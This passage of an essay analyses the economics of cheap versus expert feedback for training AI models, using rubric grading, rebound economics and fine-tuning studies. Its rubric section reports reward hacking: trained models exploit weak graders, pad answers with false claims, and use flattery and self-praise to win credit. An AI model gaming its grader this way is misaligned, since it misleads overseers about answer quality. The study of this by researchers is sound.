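Other studies measured agreement differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these. In *LexRubric* (2026), which covers legal tasks, the grader agreed with three legal experts on 79% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 on reasoning problems, but the human graders were two of the paper's authors. Rubrics do seem to help. In *iRULER* (2026), a model's essay scores agreed better with those of two experienced teachers when it used a rubric (0.88 on a similar scale) than when it didn't (0.76).

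How closely models match people's judgments also depends on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on questions about culture. For answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. For two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high. Clarifying the rubric doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that doing so made model graders agree more with one another but not with people. A developer therefore can't check a cheap grader just by comparing it with other models.

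### What a rubric leaves out

Even a grader that applies every criterion in a rubric correctly may judge the work poorly overall. An expert can read a legal analysis and see that it misses the point, while a rubric covers only what its author thought to list. The objection is that a rubric replaces one hard judgment with many easy ones that don't add up to it. If so, a developer who buys a million rubric scores is buying more training data rather than harder supervision.

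Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, a training-data company, as do most of the *Rubrics as Rewards* team. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied, and the researchers measured the share that all three rejected.

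| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on medical criteria | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel on science criteria | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New medical credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New science credits that the panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A grader that looks acceptable before training can become much less reliable during training, as the model learns which answers the grader wrongly accepts. The most common error was giving credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Paying for a better grader prevented most of this.

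The strong grader didn't fix the rubrics. The panel preferred the model trained with that grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics to compare medical answers, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

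One limit of this result is that the judges without rubrics were also models, which may penalize long answers more than a doctor would. The experiment also used a small model and automatically generated rubrics. But that model's HealthBench score rose throughout training, even as the panel came to prefer the original model. A higher score on a rubric-based test, including the gain that Gunjal and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence that answers have improved overall. Their gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is better evidence that training with rubrics can also produce real improvement.

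Defenders of rubrics can reply that the hard judgment goes into choosing and weighting the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting quality into criteria makes RL possible on tasks with no other automatic check. An imperfect rubric may still be better than the alternatives, since Gunjal and colleagues got worse results from a single overall score. Developers can also repair rubrics by adding penalties for false or irrelevant claims. Another approach, from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), is to prioritize criteria that software can check and show the grader only the evidence it needs.

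But penalties work only for faults that someone has noticed, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise among the tricks that models have learned under rubrics. Whether rubrics provide harder supervision therefore depends on whether experts keep reading whole answers and revising the criteria during training. If the lawyer in the contract example reads four answers after each of the five passes, that adds $1,000 and brings the average to about $17.50 per answer. This is more than three times the cost of using the rubric unchecked, but about a third of the cost of having the lawyer judge every answer.

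## What does economics predict when some feedback gets cheaper?

AI has made both contract judgments and comparisons of short summaries cheaper, but the price of comparisons has fallen by a larger proportion. One contract judgment used to cost as much as 75 comparisons, and with a regularly checked rubric it now costs as much as 3,500. A developer's response depends on how much more supervision it wants when the price falls and how well easy labels can replace hard ones.

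### Can a lower price raise the bill?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use. Many people in Britain expected them to make the country's coal last longer, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, he reasoned, the iron trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls and people buy more of it, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved.

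In the case of feedback, money takes the place of coal and labels take the place of iron. AI lowers the cost of each label, and the rebound is the share of the expected saving that the developer spends on additional labels. If the developer ends up spending more on labels than before, the rebound is over 100%, which economists call backfire.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, $e$. Suppose that a 1% fall in price always raises the number of labels bought by about $e$ percent. Then the quantity $Q$ and the total spending $pQ$ at a price $p$ are

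$$Q = A\,p^{-e} \qquad \text{and} \qquad pQ = A\,p^{1-e}$$

where $A$ is a constant. A tenfold fall in price multiplies the quantity by $10^{e}$ and the spending by $10^{e-1}$. The table shows what this means for a developer that buys 100,000 labels at $1 each before the price drops to 10 cents. If it bought no more labels than before, it would save $90,000.

| Elasticity | Labels bought | Spending | Share of the $90,000 saving lost |
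|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $10,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 316,000 | $31,600 | 24% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 3,160,000 | $316,000 | 340% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer gets three times as many labels and still keeps most of the saving. At 1.5, its bill more than triples. Any elasticity above 1 causes backfire, meaning that the developer spends more in total than before.

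Jevons's most striking evidence came from Scotland, where ironworks had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, while their total coal consumption had risen tenfold. Iron output must therefore have risen more than thirtyfold. Efficiency is unlikely to explain all of that growth. Even if coal had been the only cost of making iron, and the price of iron had fallen to a third, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 3. Coal was only part of the cost, and Britain was building railways and steamships that needed iron anyway.

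Jevons expected savings on the coal that households burned, about a third of the total, to mostly last. His argument was about industry, where a lower cost can make entirely new uses worthwhile. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that nobody could afford to run it, so it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Feedback during RL is similar. Few developers would pay people $670,000 to compare a million pairs of answers, but GPT-6 Luna can do it for about $1,200. Much of the demand for very cheap labels may come from uses like this, which didn't exist at the old price.

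### What energy economists have measured

Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, brought the argument into modern energy policy. Forecasters assumed that a 1% gain in an appliance's efficiency would cut energy demand by 1%. Khazzoom objected that this calculation was mechanical, since people may use an appliance more when it costs less to run. Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, replied that a mandatory standard must raise the combined cost of buying and running the appliance, so people would use it less and energy use would fall.

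The disagreement shows that the total cost matters, including setup. A developer that chooses to switch to AI labels presumably expects to pay less overall, even after writing instructions and auditing a sample, so Khazzoom's argument fits better. A rule that forced developers to audit every batch of AI labels at great expense would be closer to the case Besen and Johnson had in mind.

In 1992 the energy economist Harry Saunders extended the idea to a whole economy, using a growth model with capital, labor and energy, and found that backfire can occur. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, object that this result follows from how the model is built, because its consumers treat energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for other goods. If the model required inputs in fixed proportions, there would be no rebound. According to Stern (2020),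 a 2009 review by Steve Sorrell found only "suggestive or indirect" evidence for backfire, though Sorrell thought economy-wide rebound was probably larger than most people assumed.

Measured rebound is usually well below 100%. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of a new air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If its owner runs it more and saves only 9, the rebound is 10%. For driving and household electricity, the studies they trust most imply a direct rebound of 5% to 40%, and mostly 5% to 25%. These studies treat the elasticity as the rebound, so an elasticity of 0.5 means a rebound of 50%. This works for small price changes, but as the table shows, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a rebound of only 24% when the price falls tenfold.

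Gillingham and colleagues put the rebound at 20% to 40% once they include what people do with the money they save. They guess that the economy-wide rebound seldom exceeds 60%. *Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half* (Brockway, 2021) reports a later review, which found that economy-wide effects may erode more than half of the potential energy savings. A rebound of that size would still leave some energy saved.

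The response is probably stronger for labels than energy studies have found for energy. The most reliable of those studies cover only the short or medium run, and people can adjust more over longer periods by changing their car or moving house. A developer can also easily use a hundred times as many labels, as long as they still improve the model, whereas nobody will drive a hundred times as far because fuel has become cheaper.

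There are also reasons to expect a weaker response. In Jevons's account, cheaper coal makes iron cheaper, so customers buy more iron. Labels are such a small part of a model's cost that a lower label price barely affects what customers pay, and each additional label also takes computing power to train on. So if backfire happens, it will probably be because developers want more labels per model, not because customers want more models.

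AI labels also differ from human ones in more than price. Gillingham and colleagues warn that such differences can make a rebound look bigger than the price change alone would produce. They cite a program in Mexico that helped households replace old appliances. Electricity use fell only 7% after people replaced a refrigerator, and it rose after they replaced an air conditioner, perhaps because the new machines were larger or quieter. AI labels arrive sooner than human ones, which encourages developers to use more of them, but they repeat the same mistakes, which ought to discourage heavier use. An elasticity estimated from price alone would leave out both effects.

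### Easy and hard labels in one budget

Rebound describes spending on the thing that became cheaper. It doesn't say whether a developer will buy more or less of something else, such as hard labels. For that, a common approach is a model with constant elasticity of substitution. Let $E$ be the number of easy labels, $H$ the number of hard ones and $V$ their combined value for training:

$$V = \left[a\,E^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + (1-a)\,H^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right]^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

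The weight $a$ reflects how useful easy labels are. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how readily the developer replaces one kind with the other. If hard labels become 1% more expensive relative to easy ones, the ratio of easy to hard labels rises by about $s$ percent. (At exactly $s=1$ the formula turns into a product of powers, but the results below still hold.)

A high $s$ means that enough easy labels can make up for missing hard ones. This would be true if a model could learn from easy tasks how to do work that is hard to judge. When $s$ is close to zero, the developer needs easy and hard labels in nearly fixed proportions, so additional easy labels are almost useless without more hard ones.

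A developer that gets the most value for its money divides its spending according to

$$\frac{p_E E}{p_H H} = k\left(\frac{p_H}{p_E}\right)^{s-1}$$

where $k$ is a constant. If $s$ is above 1, spending shifts toward whatever has become relatively cheaper. If $s$ is below 1, it shifts toward whatever has become relatively more expensive.

Suppose a developer splits $1 million equally between easy labels at $1 each and hard labels at $100 each. Then the price of an easy label falls to 10 cents, so a hard label costs 1,000 times as much as an easy one instead of 100 times. The ratio of easy-label to hard-label spending is multiplied by $10^{s-1}$, where $s$ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

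| | Easy labels | Hard labels | Spending on hard labels | Hard share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 500,000 | 5,000 | $500,000 | 1.0% |
| After, with $s = 0.5$ | 2.4 million | 7,600 | $760,000 | 0.3% |
| After, with $s = 1$ | 5 million | 5,000 | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| After, with $s = 2$ | 9.1 million | 910 | $91,000 | 0.01% |

With $s = 0.5$, the developer buys almost five times as many easy labels but spends less than half as much on them. It puts the $260,000 it saves into hard labels and gets 52% more of them. A developer that suddenly buys millions of easy labels may therefore also be spending more on hard ones. With $s = 2$, the developer buys 82% fewer hard labels. The hard share of labels falls in all three cases.

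The size of the budget matters as well. A developer may spend more in total because supervision has become better value, or it may be satisfied with its model and keep some of the money. Let $P$ be the cost of one unit of $V$, bought in the cheapest mixture, and let $\eta$ be the elasticity of demand for supervision as a whole. Then the number of hard labels varies as

$$H \propto P^{\,s-\eta}$$

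when the price of hard labels stays the same. Cheaper easy labels lower $P$. Hard labels therefore increase if $\eta$ is greater than $s$ and decrease if it is smaller. A fixed budget is the case where $\eta = 1$, which is why the results in the table change direction at $s = 1$.

Even when easy labels readily replace hard ones, a developer can keep buying as many hard labels as before if its demand for supervision grows fast enough. If $s$ and $\eta$ are both 2, the developer still buys 5,000 hard labels, along with 50 million easy ones, but its budget has to grow to $5.5 million. Hard labels can also fall when $s$ is low and easy labels are a poor replacement. With $s = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the developer cuts hard labels to about 3,900 and leaves nearly half of its budget unspent.

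AI companies have also been growing quickly for reasons unrelated to the price of labels. In this model, a company with a bigger budget buys more of both kinds of label, whatever the value of $s$. So if a growing company spends more on hard labels, that is weak evidence that savings on easy labels paid for the increase.

The model also assumes that a developer can buy as many hard labels as it likes at $100 each. This is reasonable for one small buyer, but if all the large developers want more cardiologists at once, some of the money will go into higher pay. Suppose that spending on specialists rises 52% across the industry, and that a 1% rise in pay brings in 0.5% more hours of their work. Pay then rises by about 32%, and the number of labels by only 15%. Over several years, hours should respond more to pay, as more specialists learn that the work exists.

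Fixed costs also complicate the prediction. In the formula, a developer can shift any amount of money from easy to hard labels, but a small saving may not cover the cost of starting to collect a new kind of hard label. The developer may then buy more of the labels it already knows how to get, and move into new areas only occasionally, in large steps.

### Which part of the cost AI removes

AI lowers some costs proportionally more than others. It can remove a cost that is the same for every label, such as assigning the task to a contractor and processing the payment, or it can shorten the judgment itself. The Alchian–Allen theorem, from a 1964 textbook by the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen, explains why this difference matters.

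The theorem is usually explained with shipping. If a good apple costs 20 cents and a poor one 10 cents, the good apple is twice as expensive. If each costs 10 cents to ship, customers in another city pay 30 cents for a good apple and 20 cents for a poor one, so the good apple is only one and a half times as expensive for them. Adding the same fixed charge to both products makes the better one relatively cheaper, so distant customers should buy a larger proportion of good apples than local customers do.

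Removing a fixed charge has the opposite effect. Suppose an easy label costs $2 and a hard one $20, including $1 of overhead each. The hard label costs 10 times as much. If software eliminates the overhead, the prices fall to $1 and $19, and the hard label costs 19 times as much. The developer saves $1 on either label, which is half the original price of the easy one but a twentieth of the original price of the hard one.

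The theorem is about the mix of easy and hard labels, so the number of hard labels may still rise. A developer that initially splits a $1 million budget equally between the two would start with 250,000 easy and 25,000 hard labels. If the overhead disappears and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, it would buy about 420,000 easy and 30,500 hard labels. If the elasticity is 2, the number of hard labels would fall to about 18,100, even though they are cheaper too.

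Help that saves the most work on long judgments instead makes hard labels cheaper relative to easy ones. If a model finds the relevant clauses in a contract and halves the lawyer's work, the price of a hard label falls from $20, including $1 of overhead, to $10.50. An easy label still costs $2 because it required hardly any reading. The hard label now costs about five times as much as the easy one rather than ten, which gives a developer a reason to shift its mixture toward hard labels.

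In practice, the relative price of hard supervision has mostly risen. Even when no one checks the rubric, a contract judgment now costs as much as 1,000 summary comparisons.

This makes further progress on hard tasks valuable if the two kinds of labels complement each other. In the earlier example with $s = 0.5$, easy labels already cost 10 cents. Cutting that price another tenfold, to one cent, would reduce the cost of a unit of supervision by 30%. Halving the price of a hard label, from $100 to $50, would reduce it by 40%, almost as much as if easy labels became free. The developer should therefore be more interested in a tool that saves its experts an hour than in an even cheaper automatic grader. It would have much less reason to want the expert tool if the elasticity of substitution were high.

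### What happened when code became cheap

No study has directly estimated $s$ for easy and hard labels. Software offers a rough comparison, because AI has made code much cheaper to write while careful review still takes a person's time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the product. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

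By April 2026 each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers got a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times by comparing developers' output before and after they began to use AI and removing changes that affected everybody at once. Developers don't seem to be splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, since the median size rose from 35 to 61 lines.

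The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the rest of the human reviews were approvals without comments.

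The table combines these percentages with the growth in volume, for every 100 pull requests that the company handled before it set its target. The combined figures give a different impression from the percentages alone, which suggest a retreat from human judgment.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
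| With written comments from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that got written comments from a person rose by about two-thirds, though their share of all pull requests nearly halved. Making code easier to produce led to a larger amount of careful review, but also to far more code that nobody looked at. This resembles the developer in the model who buys more of both kinds of label, with volume growing much faster.

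The company's policies influenced the choice between the two, however. It had announced a target for the number of pull requests but none for the quality of review, and measurable targets attract effort. It also put no limit on spending for AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The company was short of reviewers' time but not money. A company with a fixed budget might have chosen differently.

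Other firms have made similar choices. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes organizations that now have more AI-assisted pull requests than people can review. Some developers insist that people stay involved at every step, while the company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to study what became of the additional code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools combined, commits (saved batches of changes) rose 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose 50%, and finished releases rose only 30%.

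The number of new iOS apps released each month also rose, from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow, and the share of new iOS apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or users have no time to find them.

To explain the shrinking effect, they treat software as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with additional effort, such as reviewing or integrating the code. If the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$ and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by

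$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly a stage depends on what it receives, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and effort. The paper fitted both to the effects of autocomplete, an early tool that only suggests code as a developer types, and got $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. The table applies the formula repeatedly, starting from the measured increase in lines of code.

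| Stage | Measured increase with autocomplete | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The fit is good, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five measurements, and the researchers call the result suggestive. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%, because code is of little use without the effort that turns it into a product.

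If the same elasticity applied to labels, the developer with $1 million would buy about 1.5 million easy labels and 8,500 hard ones, spending 85% of the money on hard supervision. The comparison supports this prediction only in part, because code and review are successive stages in making one product, whereas easy and hard labels are separate inputs to training the same model. The estimate applies more naturally to AI labels and the people who check them, because checking also comes after labeling.

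The effect also depends on which stages of the process AI helps with. Newer coding agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the autocomplete formula predicts, presumably because they help with the later stages too. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between writing and shipping to narrow as AI takes on more of the work that now holds releases back. The equivalent for feedback would be AI that reliably judges research plans or legal strategy. Hard labels would then become cheap too, and developers would have less reason to favor easy ones.

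The two studies differ on what happens when nobody checks the work. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, AI output that needs human review is useless without it. The company that He and colleagues studied merged a growing share of its code without human review, yet the share of changes it later reversed did not rise. Perhaps AI review was good enough for those changes, but reversals are a crude measure. He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and don't show whether code has become harder to maintain. Similarly, a developer that trains on unchecked labels will treat easy labels as a good substitute for hard ones if its tests can't detect what the hard ones would have added.

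## Does fine-tuning gain more from extra labels or from better ones?

Fine-tuning experiments test how well cheap labels replace expensive ones more directly than software does, because a researcher can train the same model on different mixtures of labels and compare the results. Most of these experiments vary label accuracy on tasks that are fairly easy to judge, so they don't measure the elasticity between easy and hard labels. They do give some idea of when a developer has bought enough cheap labels.

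### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of a model's answers are good, and about half of them are. A labeler who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are random, gives 70 right labels in every 100. The 30 wrong labels cancel out 30 of the right ones, leaving a net signal of 40. If $q$ is the labeler's accuracy, the signal is $2q-1$ times as strong as it would be with perfect labels, while the random variation stays about the same. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The information in one label, compared with a perfect one, is therefore

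$$(2q-1)^2$$

At 70% accuracy this comes to 0.16, so the developer needs 6.25 times as many labels.

| Accuracy of the labels | Number that matches 100 perfect labels | Break-even price, if a perfect label costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 123 | $0.81 |
| 90% | 156 | $0.64 |
| 80% | 278 | $0.36 |
| 70% | 625 | $0.16 |
| 60% | 2,500 | $0.04 |
| 55% | 10,000 | $0.01 |

A weak label (one that is wrong more often than an expert's) is a better buy than a perfect label that costs ten times as much if the weak label's accuracy is above about 66%. A half-cent comparison from GPT-6 Sol would have to be right only 54% of the time to be a better buy than a 67-cent human comparison, even if people never made mistakes.

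This arithmetic overstates the value of weak labels because it assumes that good and bad answers are about equally common. If 90% of the answers are good, the developer needs almost 16 times as many labels at 70% accuracy, because the labeler's random errors outnumber the few real faults. The arithmetic also assumes that errors are random, which matters even more.

AI labelers often make the same mistake every time. Suppose a grader always approves one kind of bad answer, so it puts the share of good answers at 55% when the true share is 50%. The expected squared error of an estimate from $n$ labels is

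$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias, here 0.05, and $v$ is the variance of a single label, about 0.25. Buying more labels shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched. A hundred perfect labels have no bias and an error of $0.25/100$, which equals $0.05^2$. They do as well as an unlimited number of the grader's labels. Even if the bias were a single percentage point, 2,500 perfect labels would be enough to match any number of biased ones.

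A model trained on such labels can also learn the mistake as part of the task, as models did when they exploited weak graders during rubric training. A developer therefore needs to know what kinds of errors a cheap labeler makes, as well as how many.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

A developer can combine biased labels with expensive ones. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a labeling budget to estimate a statistic as precisely as possible. Two AI models first guess the answer to every example for free. For each example, the buyer can then pay a person to say which guess is closer to the truth, or pay more for the true answer.

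In the simpler version, where the buyer doesn't pick individual examples, the rule compares prices with information. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the information that a true answer adds to the AI guesses, and $G_{\text{pref}}$ the information that a preference adds. Preferences belong in the mixture if

$$\frac{\text{price of a true answer}}{\text{price of a preference}} > \frac{G_{\text{true}}}{G_{\text{pref}}}$$

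For instance, if a true answer adds five times as much information as a preference, preferences are worth buying if a true answer costs more than five times as much.

The buyer still needs some true answers, however cheap preferences become. Dong and colleagues prove that as the share of true answers approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit, provided that true answers contain information that preferences lack. For example, if two AI raters both score a message's politeness several points too high, a person can say which score is less wrong, but that comparison doesn't reveal how far off either score is.

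The researchers tested the method by estimating how politeness varies with hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the free guesses. The mixed purchase gave narrower confidence intervals than spending everything on true answers, with about the intended 90% coverage. But the preferences in this test came from a formula that compared each guess with the human score, so they contained none of the errors real annotators would make. The researchers also did not train a model on the mixture, so their result is better evidence about auditing and correcting AI labels than about fine-tuning.

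### Weak labels first, accurate labels later

Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off in fine-tuning. They used two-choice versions of standard language tests, such as picking the more sensible ending to a passage, and set the price of an accurate label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5, a small model with half a billion parameters. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the weak labels, then on accurate labels for different examples. They stopped each stage when validation accuracy leveled off, and counted the validation labels toward the budget.

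They found three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind for training to level off, so all the money should go to weak ones. In the mixed regime, it can afford enough weak labels but not enough accurate ones, so it does best by training on many weak labels and then spending the rest of the money to correct their errors. In the quality-dominant regime, it can afford enough accurate labels to do without weak ones.

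The table shows the best results for each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last column gives the calculated contents of each mixture, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | About 1,200 weak and 135 accurate |
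| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 420 weak and 980 accurate |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | About 4,100 accurate |

With a budget of $257, weak labels make up nine-tenths of the mixture but less than half of the spending. When the budget grows to $1,025, the best number of weak labels falls from about 1,200 to 420. In the economic model with a constant elasticity of substitution, by contrast, a developer with more money always buys more of both kinds. Weak labels here are an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they get richer. If other developers' training works the same way, a large saving on labels should eventually lead them to choose more accurate ones.

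The exact turning point is uncertain, though. When results are averaged over five tasks instead of three, the best mixture at $1,024 already contains no weak labels. At $1,025, two variations on the training method also reached 82% accuracy, but with 90% weak labels. The choice of mixture seems to make little difference around that budget.

Other ways of using the same labels sometimes helped as much as changing the mixture. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy at a $65 budget from 70% to 75%. Using the accurate labels for examples where the model was least certain after the first stage raised accuracy at a $257 budget from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the experiment's random variation.

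Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 accurate examples did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so the researchers found no budget at which weak labels were better for that model. They note that its earlier training may have made these questions unusually easy for it. Still, the pattern suggests that larger models enter the quality-dominant regime on smaller budgets.

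A few accurate labels can plausibly be enough if the model already has the knowledge and only has to learn what the developer is asking for. Mallen and Belrose argue that this was the case in their experiments, since a few dozen or a few hundred examples improved answers to unrelated questions. A model that has to learn something new may need far more labels.

The experiment is also limited because the models are small by current standards, the tasks have only two possible answers, and the tests can't show whether a model is more than 99% reliable. The weak labeler had also learned each task from 8,000 correct labels, which would have cost more than any budget in the table. The study is still good evidence that the best mixture changes with the budget, but its dollar thresholds aren't a guide to what a large lab should buy.

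### A thousand demonstrations or a million?

In 2023, an experiment called LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers for the model to imitate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this approach to teaching a student with a few examples that capture the idea instead of hundreds of poor ones.

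*LIMO* (2025) extended the argument from following instructions to reasoning. Its theory is that a few good demonstrations can activate abilities the model already has, as long as the model has room to work through many steps before it answers. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 project likewise chose about 1,000 difficult problems. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to improve reasoning, and in extreme cases ten are enough.

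On the other side, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, got their best results with 1.2 million examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model's step-by-step solutions to problems in math, code and science. The model did better when trained on their data than on the small sets from LIMO and s1. The table shows how their models improved on AIME, an American math competition, and on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

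| Training data | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

More data alone doesn't explain these gains. The last step added only a fifth more examples but raised the AIME score by 14.6 points. The two earlier steps multiplied the data roughly sevenfold and ninefold, and each raised the score by about 13 points. Those earlier steps also added new kinds of questions, so their gains didn't come only from quantity.

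More than 1,000 smaller experiments help separate the causes. Most kept the number of examples at 31,600 and changed one part of the recipe. The choice of questions mattered a great deal. The average math score was 58.8% with the best source of math questions and 38.6% with a poor one. Quantity also mattered, since having the teacher model answer each question up to 16 times gave significant gains without adding new questions.

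Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out wrong answers and, surprisingly, none improved the results significantly. A solution that ends in the wrong number may still contain a lot of useful reasoning, and a filter also removes good attempts at the hardest problems. Errors in demonstrations can still matter. The October survey describes work in which selecting solutions for relevant, coherent steps improved performance. Together, these findings suggest that accuracy of the final answer, the easiest kind of quality to check, isn't always the kind worth paying for.

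Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, repeated the exercise for AI agents that write code and use a computer. They compared 95 sources of tasks by training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples from each. Scores on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, ranged from zero to 32%. They then trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 100,000 examples built from the best sources, and it averaged 44.8% across seven tests. The best earlier model trained on open data used 264,000 examples and averaged 40.9%.

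So a smaller set of better examples beat a larger one, but the smaller set still had 100,000 examples, a hundred times as many as LIMO. Scores on the new dataset rose with its size, and it outperformed other open datasets at every size tested. But in the largest runs, repeating the best few sources brought diminishing returns, so the team added new ones. Once a developer has used a good source heavily, the next dollar may be better spent on a second source, even if it looked slightly worse in a small test.

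Raoof and colleagues got better results from selecting tasks than from making them harder. They had models rewrite task descriptions to add constraints or increase difficulty, but none of these changes reliably improved on the originals. Selecting tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses raised the average score by about three points over random selection. Response length is a rough sign of how hard a task is to do, but it doesn't show how hard the task is to judge.

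### Why both sides can be right

LIMA and LIMO test whether a small training set can make a model good at something, while OpenThoughts tests whether a larger set can make it better. These are mostly different questions, so both results can be true, and several differences between the experiments help explain how.

The gain from extra labels depends partly on what the model has already learned. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that performance levels off beyond about 1,000 examples. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% after training on 200 or 500 examples and 46.7% after 800, a drop of one problem on a 30-problem test. But DeepSeek had already trained this model, R1-Distill-7B, on about 800,000 demonstrations, so the result provides little evidence about how many examples a model needs to reach that stage. Additional examples also shortened the model's average reasoning from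 16,400 tokens to 11,200, a benefit the score doesn't measure.

How much extra labels help also depends on the skill being taught. A model can learn to answer in a helpful format from relatively few examples, because the format changes little between questions. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that Llama 7B's ability to follow instructions improved rapidly with the first demonstrations and then barely at all. Competition math and software repair have many more parts to learn, and a small model probably hasn't mastered them during its original training. This fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that smaller models need more examples.

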